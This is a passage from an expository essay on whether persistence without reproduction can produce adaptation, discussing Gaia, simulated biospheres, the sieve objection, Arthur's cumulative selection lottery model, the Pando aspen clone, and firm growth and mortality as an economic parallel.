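| 500 | 0.1002% | about 3,670 | fewer than 1 | Better after an initial period |
| 300 | 0.0602% | about 5,480 | about 24 | Better by less |
| 100 | 0.0202% | about 8,170 | about 1,330 | Worse on average |

With a starting distance of 500, the biospheres in the first two groups died at similar rates at first, but many of those whose microbes could alter the temperature went on to live far longer than any in the null group. With a starting distance of 100, the ability to alter the temperature did more harm than good.

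This happened because the temperature wandered at random. Many random paths from a bad starting point lead somewhere better, but most paths from a good one lead somewhere worse. One simulated biosphere with an ideal temperature of 300 settled at about −1,000, and by the formula its probability of extinction more than quadrupled. Survival rates in the second group were similar at all three starting distances, while the null group's performance changed the most.

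Feedback stopped the temperature from wandering so far. When microbes overheated their surroundings, they grew more slowly and produced less heat, and the inflowing liquid cooled the system. But feedback could also kill a young biosphere. Nicholson and colleagues set the growth rate, as a fraction of its maximum, at exp(−(*τD*)²), where *τ* is the microbes' sensitivity to temperature. With *D* at 500 and *τ* at 0.003, growth began at about 11 per cent of its maximum and the microbes soon starved. The same happened with *D* at 300 and *τ* at 0.005, which gives the same starting growth rate.

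At a distance of 300 and a sensitivity of 0.003, a few biospheres with feedback outlived every one without it. At a distance of 100, feedback improved survival at all three sensitivities tested, but these biospheres still generally did worse than the null group.

The simulation supports Doolittle's claim about populations, but only for biospheres that start in poor conditions. It also implies that a long-lived biosphere is evidence of a protective mechanism only if it has lasted longer than chance would predict from its starting conditions, and nobody knows the hazard that the early Earth faced.

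### One Earth and its rivals

Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 (quoted by Meynell and Lopez) that a Gaia shaped by selection would need a universe full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, and successful planets that spawned copies of their life on new ones. Doolittle's argument removes the need for copies, and the 10,000 simulated biospheres stand in for the dead planets, but no real biosphere other than Earth's is known.

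Hermida and Okasha accept that selection by survival can work in a population but reject applying it to a single biosphere. They argue that a chance change counts as an adaptation because selection has kept the things that have it and removed others that lack it. With only one biosphere, there are no others to remove. Lenton, who has defended Gaia for decades, concedes that a single Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection at the level of the whole system.

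Doolittle replies by looking for rivals in Earth's own past. All known life forms one clade, descended from a last universal common ancestor. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* describes his suggestion that many other early lineages competed with ours to persist, as subclones compete in the vessel of bacteria. Ours may have won because its shared biochemistry made it easier to recycle scarce nutrients and exchange genes. These lineages would form a population, but the losers left no record, so no one can compare their traits. Their competition might also explain why our lineage survived without explaining why the climate stayed mild.

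Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, treats the parts of the biosphere, such as ecosystems, as a population. He argues that selection among these parts could give Gaia adaptations if the ones that last grow to replace those that disappear. For example, suppose ecosystems that recycle well and ecosystems that recycle badly cover equal areas of a planet. If the good recyclers expand by 10 per cent and the bad ones shrink by 10 per cent, the good ones will cover 55 per cent of the total area. The planet as a whole now recycles better, although it has neither reproduced nor competed with anything.

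This works for recycling because the ecosystem that recycles gets most of the benefit. It works less well for the atmosphere because, as Lenton, Daines and colleagues point out, gases such as oxygen mix around the whole globe and build up slowly. An ecosystem that improves the air improves it equally for its neighbours, so it gains no advantage over them. They suggest that variants of a global cycle could still compete, for instance if two forms of the nitrogen cycle drew on the same limited stock of usable nitrogen.

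### Boundaries drawn to suit

A critic can also object that the rivals exist only because someone has chosen their boundaries. Neto and Doolittle admit that their subclones are arbitrary. Any cell in the vessel can be treated as a founder, so every bacterium belongs to many nested subclones. Feedback cycles are also hard to count. Lenton, Kohler and colleagues note that the Price equation, which separates selection at different levels, relies on counting objects, while a cycle is a pattern of relations.

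In the vessel, the choice of founder matters little. Once we have picked a cell, whether it has living descendants next week is a matter of fact, and a subclone with a mutation that speeds up division has better prospects no matter who picked it. The choice matters more for ecosystems because it can determine whether anything was lost, as it did on the reef in year 90.

Lenton, Kohler and colleagues suggest evidence that would make their boundaries less arbitrary. In the savannahs of South America, Africa, India and Australia, grasses, grazing animals and fire together keep out trees, but the species differ. If the same feedback loops arise repeatedly from unrelated parts, and places that have them keep their character for longer, the loops are more than a convenient description. Similar climates could also explain the resemblance, so researchers would have to compare savannahs with other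 vegetation under the same climate. Early evidence comes from transplant experiments in Africa, which found that fire limits the spread of trees there more than climate does.

### Whether Gaia needs a Darwinian account

Some people who take Gaia seriously do not want to explain it by natural selection. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) argue in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with evolution but need not follow from it, just as weather forecasters do not use the equations of quantum mechanics. In their view, whether persistence explains something does not depend on whether biologists call it Darwinian.

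They also think Doolittle's account omits half the subject, because Gaia includes oceans, rocks and air, which do not belong to any clade. They prefer simulations to verbal models such as the vessel of bacteria, and point out that a very similar computer model already existed. Nicholson and colleagues had adapted that model to test selection by survival.

Arthur and Wilkinson call selection by survival almost a tautology, since it amounts to saying that survivors are able to survive. They add that it becomes informative when the persisting entities also change. If none of the invented biospheres above could acquire a mechanism, the survivors would be no different from the original thousand.

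Meynell and Lopez reach a similar conclusion by arguing that Dawkins showed only that Gaia is not a *Darwinian individual*, a member of a population that can undergo natural selection. Gaia could still be an organism, because something is an organism if its parts depend on each other and maintain the whole. Organisms persist but need not reproduce. Lenton disagrees that Gaia is an organism, because organisms constantly exchange materials with their surroundings, while Earth keeps nearly all of its own. He quotes Margulis's remark that "no organism eats its own waste products".

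Without selection on the biosphere as a whole, however, it is hard to say that anything in it has the *function* of keeping Earth habitable. Hermida and Okasha distinguish a function from a by-product. Earthworms burrow for their own benefit, and the richer plant life that results is a by-product. They allow that a by-product at one level can become a function at a higher one, but only if the trait helps the larger unit last or multiply and selection among the smaller units does not explain that link.

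Their test applies more easily to reefs than to planets. Sponges feed for their own benefit, so recycling starts as a by-product. Recycling has a function for the reef if reefs that recycle well last longer than reefs that do not, and not just because some sponges outcompete others. Biologists could check this by comparing many reefs.

### Comparing functional configurations

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, a 2026 proposal in *Peer Community Journal*. They build on a 2023 paper by Wong and colleagues, which applied the idea of selection to things that do not replicate, such as minerals and stars. Their unit is the *functional configuration*, an arrangement of parts that helps a system to last. Examples include microbial films, tumours and ecosystems. New configurations form as parts come together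 or rearrange, and some last longer than others.

Thomas and colleagues claim only that the proposal is useful for describing and comparing systems. They do not offer a rival causal mechanism. Where a collective lasts because its members reproduce at different rates, ordinary selection among the members remains the explanation. Thomas and colleagues add that a configuration can harm some of its members and still persist because it stabilises the whole.

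They require several configurations to exist at the same time. This excludes the successive states of one system, and therefore sequential selection. It also excludes the biosphere, which they call unsuitable because it is unique, although their table gives Gaia as an example.

Reefs are ecosystems whose members are replaced. Suppose biologists follow 30 reefs with strong sponge loops and 30 with weak ones for 50 years, and 6 of the strong-loop reefs and 15 of the weak-loop reefs lose their coral. The strong loop would then be the more persistent configuration. The biologists would still have to study how the corals and sponges lived and died to find out whether the loop protected the coral or both did well in cleaner water.

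## Testing whether persistence alone can produce adaptation

If reefs with strong sponge loops outlast reefs with weak ones, strong loops will become more common among the reefs that remain. But this does not explain how any reef came to have a strong loop. Critics of treating persistence as a kind of fitness argue that the same is true of every such case, because survival removes less durable items but cannot make anything new.

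### The sieve objection

Van Valen gave the standard illustration in 1989, in a passage that Bourrat quotes. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. When it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore. The surviving grains are, on average, more resistant than those in the original rock. Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world, although he granted that the lack of reproduction made it less flexible. Weathering acts as a *sieve*, which removes the less durable items from a fixed stock without creating anything new or making any grain tougher.

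The same thing happens to living things that never reproduce. Among 1,000 of them, for example, half might have a hazard of 0.01 a year and the other half 0.05.

| Year | Durable type | Fragile type | Total | Durable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 50 | 303 | 41 | 344 | 88% |
| 200 | 68 | under 1 | 68 | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The durable trait has spread from half the stock to nearly all of it, but no new trait has appeared and the stock is running out.

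Mutation helps only a little. Suppose that a change that halves an entity's hazard arises once in 100,000 years of life. The 1,000 entities live a combined total of about 60,000 years before they die out, so the chance that at least one of them improves is 45 per cent. An improved entity of the durable type lives for another 200 years on average, which gives it a 1 in 500 chance of improving again. The chance that any entity improves twice is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

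Now suppose that the entities reproduce and their number stays at 1,000. An improvement arises about once a century. If the first spreads to every entity, the next will arise about a century later in an entity that already has the first, and a third can follow in the same way.

Several rounds of sieving are no better than one. Arthur borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which someone pours beads into a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom. The finest mesh alone would have given the same result, even though the beads seem to go through many steps of selection.

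Papale states the objection by distinguishing explanations of a trait's distribution from explanations of its origin. Persistence can explain why the durable type went from 50 to 88 per cent of the stock. It does little to explain how a complicated trait originates, because the durable type's numbers fall from 500 to 68 even as its share rises, leaving it fewer and fewer chances to improve.

Papale directs this argument at Bouchard, who could answer that suckers replace the trunks that die, so an aspen grove does not dwindle. Papale replies that the grove is then a population of trunks (or cells) that reproduce. The best trunks spread by leaving more copies, which would be selection by reproduction below the level of the grove. Bouchard's defenders therefore have to find a way to replace losses without reproduction, or show that a single entity can adapt without any population.

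### Starting from survivors

Bourrat instead asks whether reproduction could evolve among entities that only survive. The 5,000 simulated entities described earlier soon died out. He then changed the rules one at a time.

First he added a single mutant that could produce new entities but passed nothing on to them, not even the ability to produce more. He gave it the highest survival rate and fertility the model allowed. It died before round 300, and the whole population was extinct by about round 700.

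Bourrat next let the mutant pass on the ability to reproduce to at most a fifth of its offspring. Numbers fell for about 15 rounds, recovered, and reached the model's ceiling by about round 100. Even very unreliable inheritance of this one ability was enough to keep the population going. But the entities with the best survival rate levelled off at about 5 per cent of the population, because each newborn drew its survival rate at random, so the population kept losing the benefit of past selection. When he made offspring inherit their parent's survival rate exactly, the best type quickly took over.

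He also let the quality of inheritance mutate. By about round 104,000 of one run, more than 99.5 per cent of the population could reproduce, although half of the mutations had made inheritance worse. In another simulation every entity could reproduce, but at first none passed on its survival rate. The average survival rate rose only from 50 to 57.5 per cent in 130,000 rounds. Then copying became nearly perfect, and the average rose quickly to the maximum.

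These simulations are good evidence that accurate inheritance can evolve from a poor beginning, but weaker evidence about persistence alone, because Bourrat put the first reproducing mutant into the population himself and every population that recovered did so by reproducing. He accepts that complicated adaptations are nearly impossible among entities that only survive, since a single entity would need a long run of lucky mutations. He sees this as a difference in probability, not in the kind of process, but a grove or reef that does not reproduce would still be very unlikely to evolve such adaptations.

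### Replacement without parents

Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, argues that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members have no parents. He divides reproduction into *multiplication*, which makes new members, and *inheritance*, which makes them resemble earlier ones. Multiplication matters because it replaces lost members, an effect he calls *generation*. Inheritance matters because it carries changes in the mix of types over to later members, an effect he calls *memory*. He argues that parents are only one way to get these two effects.

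His main illustration is a thought experiment about bacteria that cannot divide. A researcher exposes a batch to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, and synthesises a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors. After enough rounds, the most resistant type makes up nearly the whole batch, yet no bacterium is the parent of any other.

The same procedure would keep the table's population of 1,000 entities from dying out. If a machine counted the survivors every 50 years and built 1,000 new entities in the same proportions as the survivors, the durable type would make up 88 per cent after the first round and 98 per cent after the second. If the machine sometimes made a mistake that produced a still more durable entity, the next count would probably include it and the machine would build more like it, so improvements could accumulate.

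Papale turns this into a replacement for Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection in its minimal form requires two things:

- *Fitness-related variation*: members of the population differ in ways that affect how well their type keeps or increases its share.
- *Memory*: the mix of types at one time is correlated with the mix at a later time.

Weathering granite meets both conditions, since its grains differ in durability and a quartz grain remains quartz. The full form of natural selection, which can produce adaptations, also requires *regeneration*, meaning that the population can maintain or increase its size through some process that makes new members. Granite doesn't meet this condition because it has no process that replaces the grains it loses.

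Papale's best biological example is the *holobiont*, an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, young hosts pick up microbes at random from a shared pool. The microbes multiply, and holobionts with more helpful microbes leave more offspring. Then the hosts and microbes return to their pools and the cycle starts again. A new holobiont may contain microbes from dozens of earlier ones, so nobody can identify its parent. Even so, holobionts with many helpful microbes become more common.

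Papale says that his conditions come in degrees but does not say how much memory or regeneration is enough. The conditions also apply only to populations. A single grove could meet them only if it is treated as a population of trunks or cells, and its trunks do have parents.

### Zhang and Li's criticism

In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, Zhang and Li (2025) accept that a sieve is a weak kind of selection. But they deny that anyone has found a biological case in which complicated adaptations arose without parents and offspring, and they examine each proposed case.

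Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argued that prions multiply without parents, because cells make the normal protein and the existing prion contributes no material to it. Zhang and Li reply that a prion begins when the protein misfolds, not when the cell makes it, and that its parent is the older prion that serves as the template.

They agree that the holobionts in Roughgarden's model have no clear parents, but doubt that selection acts on them as wholes. If a mutation kills the host, its microbes can survive by moving to another host or living freely. A complicated adaptation would also need matching genes in the host and its microbes, but a random draw from the pool separates those genes in each generation.

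Charbonneau's natural example of memory is fish that release steroids into the water. The steroid level influences the sex of the next generation, so information about the old population reaches the new one without passing from particular parents to particular young. Zhang and Li point out that the correlation is negative, because an excess of one sex leads to more of the other. Each fish also inherits from its parents the ability to respond to steroids.

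Zhang and Li object that the researcher produces all of the adaptation in the synthetic bacteria. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people underwater. This objection depends on treating the researcher's equipment as outside the system, but viruses also rely on outside machinery to make copies, and biologists still say that viruses evolve. The example fails more clearly as evidence about nature, because nobody has found a natural process that counts survivors and builds replacements to match.

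Zhang and Li conclude that conditions without reproduction are too liberal because they admit the synthetic bacteria. They also think the conditions are too strict. Suppose a generation is half black and half white, and each black individual has three black offspring while each white one has one white offspring. The next generation is 75 per cent black. This is ordinary natural selection, but Papale says memory is stronger the more alike successive states are, and these two states differ a good deal.

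The second charge is a fair criticism of Papale's wording but a weaker one of his idea. He also describes memory as the lasting influence of past selection on the mix of types. By that standard the population in the example has excellent memory, because the third generation starts from the 75 per cent that selection produced and reaches 90 per cent. Memory would be better defined as how well a population keeps the changes that selection makes, rather than how little it changes.

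Papale had already restated his case before this criticism appeared. *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* (Papale and Doolittle, 2024) builds on the philosopher David Hull's distinction between *replicators*, which pass on their structure in copies, and *interactors*, which interact with the environment as wholes. The restated case does not answer the later objections about particular cases. Arthur cites Zhang and Li only in passing and says the study of selection by persistence is now well established.

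Arthur's own theory avoids much of the dispute because he is willing to let biologists reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce. He claims that a different process, which needs neither reproduction nor a population, can also produce adaptations.

### Arthur's lottery model

Arthur calls this process *cumulative selection*, meaning selection in which retained changes become the base for further changes. He explains it with a combination lock that has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. The lock opens when the wheels spell a particular phrase. Dawkins invented the phrase version, and Arthur calls it the lottery model because Neander invented a similar one with lottery tickets. The phrase stands for some complicated trait that already exists, not a goal that evolution aims at, and the model gives an estimate of how long random changes would take to reach that trait.

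Let *b* be the number of letters on a wheel, *L* the number of wheels, and *p* the chance (here 1/26) that a wrong wheel lands on the correct letter in one spin. The expected number of spins depends on whether correct wheels stay fixed.

| Search | Formula | Spins for 23 wheels | Spins for 46 wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: every wheel spins every time | *b*ᴸ | 3.5 × 10³² | 1.2 × 10⁶⁵ |
| Ordered: wheels become fixed from left to right | *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) | 576 | 1,151 |
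| Unordered: wheels become fixed in any order | about (ln *L* + 0.58)/*p* | 97 | 115 |

At one spin a second, the blind search for 23 letters would take about 10²⁵ years and the ordered search less than ten minutes.

We can check the ordered formula by adding up the average number of spins for each letter. The first letter takes 26. Each of the 22 later letters adds 25, because one time in 26 it comes up right on the same spin as the letter before it. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576.

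The unordered search is faster because every wrong wheel can match on any spin. With 23 wheels wrong, the first match takes little more than one spin on average, while the last remaining wheel takes 26. The average total is 26 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/23), or about 97 spins.

Real traits probably fall between the ordered and unordered cases. Arthur compares the ordered case to a word puzzle in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Every step has to be a real word, just as an organism has to stay alive at every stage of a change. The puzzle may have only one solution, or none, and if no workable path exists, accumulation cannot reach the target.

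A large population is a poor substitute for accumulation. If a billion individuals each made a billion blind attempts, they could expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters. Arthur uses the same reasoning against the idea that Earth regulates itself merely by luck, as one of very many planets. A trillion planets, each counted as one blind attempt, would be enough to find a phrase of about eight letters.

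The accumulating search, by contrast, works with a single lock that nobody copies or replaces. Arthur generalises from it to any entity that has features, and calls the values of those features at a given moment its *state*. Cumulative selection acts on the features if three conditions hold:

1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Different states persist for different lengths of time.
3. The rate of variation is below an *error threshold*, above which the entity loses good features too quickly to build on them.

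In the lock, a state with more correct letters lasts longer. With 22 wheels wrong, the next spin has a 58 per cent chance of correcting at least one, so the state lasts less than two spins on average. With one wheel wrong, it lasts 26 spins on average.

To find the threshold, Arthur gives each correct wheel a small chance ν of spinning again. If wrong wheels spin every time and can come right in any order, the threshold is

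ν = 1/((*b* − 1)(*L* − 1)),

which is 1 in 550 for the 23-letter lock. At this rate the complete phrase shows on about 36 per cent of spins in the long run. If ν is 1 per cent, it shows on about 0.6 per cent of spins, and if ν is 10 per cent, on about three in ten trillion. The search therefore gets worse gradually around the threshold, but it soon becomes hopeless. A longer phrase has a lower threshold, so more complicated traits need more reliable retention.

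Arthur treats Lewontin's conditions as a special case in which the entity is a breeding population and the features are the traits of its members. A sieve fails the first condition because it produces no variation. Random drift in eye colour fails the second if no eye colour has an advantage, and a blind search fails the third.

### Lasting states and lasting collectives

The second condition requires good *states* to last, which is different from requiring collectives in good states to last. The lock accumulates correct letters because its rules hold a wheel still once it is right. Suppose a second lock spins every wheel every time but rusts more slowly when more of its letters are right. Its good states would change as quickly as its bad ones. It would search blindly until it rusted through, and rusting more slowly would only give it more time to search.

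Bouchard's measure is the chance that a whole grove survives for some period. A grove with well-placed roots may have a low risk of dying, but this alone does not stop the roots from changing for the worse. Improvements can build up in a single grove only if something makes useful arrangements less likely to change than useless ones. A high persistence score is therefore not evidence of cumulative selection.

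Arthur himself sometimes overlooks this difference. He suggests that a clade's diversity can be under cumulative selection because clades with many species probably outlast clades with few. But this compares different clades, as a sieve does. His own conditions for cumulative selection require a single clade to stay longer in its species-rich states than in its species-poor ones.

His conditions are also easy to meet, as he acknowledges. He applies them to neural networks and to the sex ratio of an animal population. The ratio varies by chance, lasts longest near 50:50, and changes little from one generation to the next. But the ratio is a single number, so a blind search in steps of one percentage point would find the right value in about 100 tries.

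Arthur therefore uses a separate test for complexity. A trait is complex if a blind search would take unreasonably long to find it from where the entity started. Gaining two limbs where there were none would count as complex, unlike growing a slightly longer limb. A feature can meet the three conditions and still fail this test. In that case, cumulative selection may be real, but there is little for it to explain.

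### What the theory explains about Pando

Pando, Arthur's main example of a single living thing that adapts, appears to meet all three conditions. Its state is a map of its stems, showing the grove's shape and density, and it varies as stems come and go. Stems last longer in some places than others because of soil and grazing. By his figures, suckers appear within 30 to 40 metres of an existing stem, a short distance in a grove of more than 40 hectares, so the map changes slowly.

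The third condition matters here. Suppose a clone has 100 stems on good ground, where 0.9 per cent of stems die each year, and 100 on an equal area of poor ground, where 1.8 per cent die. Each stem produces 0.012 suckers a year. If the suckers come up on the same ground as their parents, there will be 246 stems on the good ground and 16 on the poor ground after 300 years, as long as there is room. If the suckers can come up anywhere in the clone, the numbers settle at about 120 and 60.

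The good ground ends up with more stems in both cases because stems live longer there. But only the first clone keeps adding to its advantage, because a dense patch produces more suckers and they stay in the patch.

This account does not require Pando's stems to differ genetically, so the scarcity of heritable differences among them does not count against it. A new sucker resembles its parent in location, which is enough for the map to carry over from one decade to the next. The account can explain why Pando is dense in some places and thin in others, and why its outline moves as conditions change.

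It does not explain how aspens came to send up suckers or share water through their roots. Pando's ancestors may have evolved those abilities while they reproduced sexually. A dense stand on good soil is also a modest kind of adaptation, since the patches can fill in any order and no new organ or ability results. We could explain the same map by calculating λ for each kind of ground, as a demographer would.

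Papale would call this reproduction by the stems and Arthur would call it growth, but the predicted map is the same either way.

### A checklist for claimed cases

Someone who claims that a collective has adapted by persisting should be able to answer these questions:

1. *What is the entity, and what is the trait?* A claim about a grove's outline needs different evidence from a claim about its roots.
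2. *Does new variation keep appearing?* If not, the process is a sieve, and it can explain only how common existing traits are.
3. *Do better versions of the trait last longer than worse ones?* In a single collective, the better version itself must be less likely to change. In a population, better versions must gain a larger share.
4. *Does the collective or population keep its gains for long enough to build on them?* Researchers should compare how often it loses an improvement with how often it acquires one.
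5. *Is there enough time?* A population has to replace its losses, by reproduction or otherwise. A single collective has to survive for as long as the search takes.
6. *How many steps did the trait need, and did the later ones depend on the earlier ones?* One lucky change may be enough to explain a simple trait.
7. *Do the parts reproduce?* If they do, ordinary selection among the parts may already explain the trait.

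Of the 60 reefs compared earlier, 24 with strong sponge loops and 15 with weak ones kept their coral, so the share of coral reefs with strong loops rose from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. Even if the loops caused this rise, it could have happened simply because reefs with weak loops lost their coral more often, so showing adaptation would take more evidence.

To claim that the reefs had adapted, biologists would need to find loops becoming stronger within reefs, or new reefs forming with strong loops where old ones had died. For example, larvae from many surviving reefs might settle on the bare rock. The new reef would then have no single parent, much like Papale's holobionts. The biologists would also have to check whether the new reefs had stronger loops than expected by chance, and whether later improvements built on that strength.

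## Firms as a precedent for scoring growth and survival

Firms pose the same problem as groves and reefs. They compete, grow and die, but few start other firms, so counting offspring would give most of them a score of zero. Economists have long scored firms by growth and survival instead, and have records of tens of thousands of firms to test those scores against.

### Routines and market shares

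Selection among firms can have a lasting effect only if something carries an advantage from one year to the next. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that *routines* do this. A routine is a firm's settled way of doing something, such as setting prices or running a production line. It can outlast the people who perform it, because new employees learn it from old ones.

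Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, notes that Nelson and Winter equate routines with genes and firms with organisms. But routines move more freely than genes. According to AcaWiki's summary of their book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, firms can destroy their routines and learn new ones by imitation. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because a firm can change during its lifetime and pass the change on.

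Imitation also lets a routine do better than the firm that invented it. If a supermarket finds a cheaper way to restock its shelves and every rival copies it, the routine spreads throughout the industry, but the supermarket gains no lasting advantage.

In Nelson and Winter's account, profitable firms reinvest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink. Later economists expressed the idea as an equation for market share:

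d*s*/d*t* = *a* · *s* · (*E* − *Ē*).

Here *s* is a firm's market share, *E* is its efficiency, and *a* sets how quickly the market responds to differences in efficiency. *Ē* is the industry's average efficiency, weighted by market share. This weighting makes the gains and losses cancel, so the shares still add up to 100 per cent. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, print the equation with a simple average, which would not generally keep the total at 100 per cent.

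Suppose firm F has 40 per cent of a market and an efficiency of 1.2, and firm G has 60 per cent and an efficiency of 1.0. If *a* is 0.5 a year, one yearly step goes as follows:

- *Ē* = 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.08.
- F's share changes by 0.5 × 0.4 × (1.2 − 1.08) = +0.024, to 42.4 per cent.
- G's share changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (1.0 − 1.08) = −0.024, to 57.6 per cent.

At these rates F passes half the market in about four years and reaches 90 per cent in about 26. Like λ for modules, *a*(*E* − *Ē*) is a growth rate, but it is relative to the industry's growth, so a firm that grows more slowly than its industry loses share.

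After one step the industry's average efficiency has risen from 1.08 to about 1.085, although neither firm has improved. The average can keep rising until F has the whole market, but it cannot pass 1.2 unless a firm finds a better routine. The equation therefore explains how existing routines become common, but not how firms learn better ones.

### How weakly efficiency predicts growth

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues tested the equation's main prediction on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They measured efficiency as value added per employee and left out firms with fewer than 20 employees.

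An industry's productivity growth can be split into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between firms. In the median industry, nearly all of the growth came from improvements within firms. Shifts towards more productive firms supplied 10 per cent of the growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in the United Kingdom. The German figure was −1 per cent, so jobs there moved slightly towards less productive firms.

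The team then found that productivity accounted for only 14 to 19 per cent of the variance in firms' sales growth in the median industry, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from recent changes in productivity. Firms that had just become more productive tended to grow, but firms with a standing lead over their rivals grew hardly any faster. This fits poorly with the equation, in which a standing lead produces growth. Dosi and colleagues add that growth may itself raise productivity, in which case these figures are too high.

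Studies of other firms and other measures also find weak or uneven links:

- Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, studied French and Italian firms. By Dosi and colleagues' account, productivity explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variance in growth.
- Coad (2007), in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Past profits had a positive effect on later growth in sales and employment, but a negative effect on growth in value added.
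- Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri followed a sample of independent American firms founded in 2004 for eight years. The more productive ones were more likely to survive, though productivity explained little of the variation in exits. Profitability had no significant effect on survival and almost none on growth.
- Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used tax records and found an inverted U, in which fixed assets grew fastest at firms of middling productivity.

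A weak link between efficiency and yearly growth could still matter over decades. In the invented market, F's sales grow about 10 percentage points a year faster than G's. Suppose each firm's growth also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 30 points, between the figures Dosi and colleagues report for France (about 20) and the United Kingdom (about 40). F would then outgrow G in only 59 per cent of years. In an industry where half the firms were like F and half like G, efficiency would explain less than 3 per cent of the variance in yearly growth. Over 25 years, though, F would have an 88 per cent chance of growing more than G.

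Some evidence fits this slower kind of selection. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that older Swedish firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, while younger ones did not. A model with permanent differences in productivity reproduced this pattern when those differences widened, but models with barriers to entry or cheaper expansion did not. This is a good reason not to dismiss lasting efficiency, but it depends on the model being right, whereas the weak yearly link is a direct measurement.

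### When a company counts as dead

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) estimated the hazard of death for 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Dividing deaths by company-years gave a hazard of 0.058 per year and a half-life of about 12 years. Other methods gave half-lives between 7 and 11 years, but the lowest figure leaves out companies still alive at the end of the study period.

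The hazard was roughly the same at every age. If some listed companies were much more durable than others, it should have fallen with age, as it did among Bourrat's simulated entities. Either durability varies little among these companies or something makes them more fragile as they age. However, Daepp and colleagues found hints that more companies survive to a great age than a constant hazard predicts.

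British data give a similar rate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years from 1948. A constant annual hazard of 0.058 would have left about 26.

These figures exclude the years before a company joins a stock market, when it is more likely to fail. Dosi and colleagues cite a finding that about half of all new firms die within five years, which implies an average hazard of about 0.14 per year. *On the Mortality of Companies* (Richmond and Roehner, 2022) covers both start-ups and mature companies in the US and UK, and reports a mortality curve shaped broadly like that of humans. The measured hazard therefore depends on when observation starts, as it did for the invented clones of type Y.

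How we define "death" matters even more. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 per cent of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded, while bankruptcy caused 4.5 per cent and liquidation 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent were companies that had only left the stock market, and 28 per cent were classed as "other". A rough calculation shows how much the half-life depends on which of these we count as deaths.

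| What counts as death | Share of recorded deaths | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disappearance from the database | 100% | 0.058 | 12 years |
| Bankruptcy, liquidation or "other" | 36% | 0.021 | 33 years |
| Bankruptcy or liquidation | 8% | 0.0046 | about 150 years |

The lower two rows assume that companies that left for other reasons were no closer to failing than those that stayed. This is doubtful, because a struggling firm may sell itself before it goes bankrupt. The true half-life for business failure is probably well under 150 years but could easily be several times the headline figure.

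An acquired firm may keep its staff, brand and routines under a new owner, or it may close within a month. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, dates from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. A database would record this as a death, but anyone who wanted to know whether the firm's methods had survived would have to look inside Takamatsu. A survival record should therefore give the date an acquired firm lost its independence and track the unit or the routines separately.

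### Whether firms form Darwinian populations

In the 1970s and 1980s, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed *organizational ecology*, which explains the variety of organisations mainly by which kinds start up and which fail. They thought most organisations were too rigid to adapt much, and described their approach as Darwinian. In 2009 Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that the approach was not Darwinian, because the populations it describes cannot evolve as biological populations do.

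They object partly to organizational ecologists' definition of a population as a set of organizations that share a form. Suppose the population is "shops that sell books over a counter". A bookshop that closes its counter and sells online has left the set, so the population can never evolve into online booksellers. A biological population has no such limit, because its members belong together through descent and mating, however much their descendants change.

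The other objection, which Reydon and Scholz (2014) make in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, is that successful firms do not produce offspring that closely resemble them. They write that organisations do not "breed true" and do not breed at all.

Dollimore accepts the complaint about definitions but thinks organizational ecology is compatible with Darwinism, though incomplete. She would complete it with Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors, treating routines as the replicators and firms as the interactors whose success or failure determines which routines spread. She also cites Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen's distinction between *subset selection*, which only eliminates, and *successor selection*, which involves replication.

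Reydon and Scholz reply that routines may well replicate, but that this does not make the firms that use them a breeding population. They see no reason to think that a routine is more likely to pass to organisations of the same kind. For example, a hospital can copy a scheduling method from an airline, and the method then belongs to no single line of descent.

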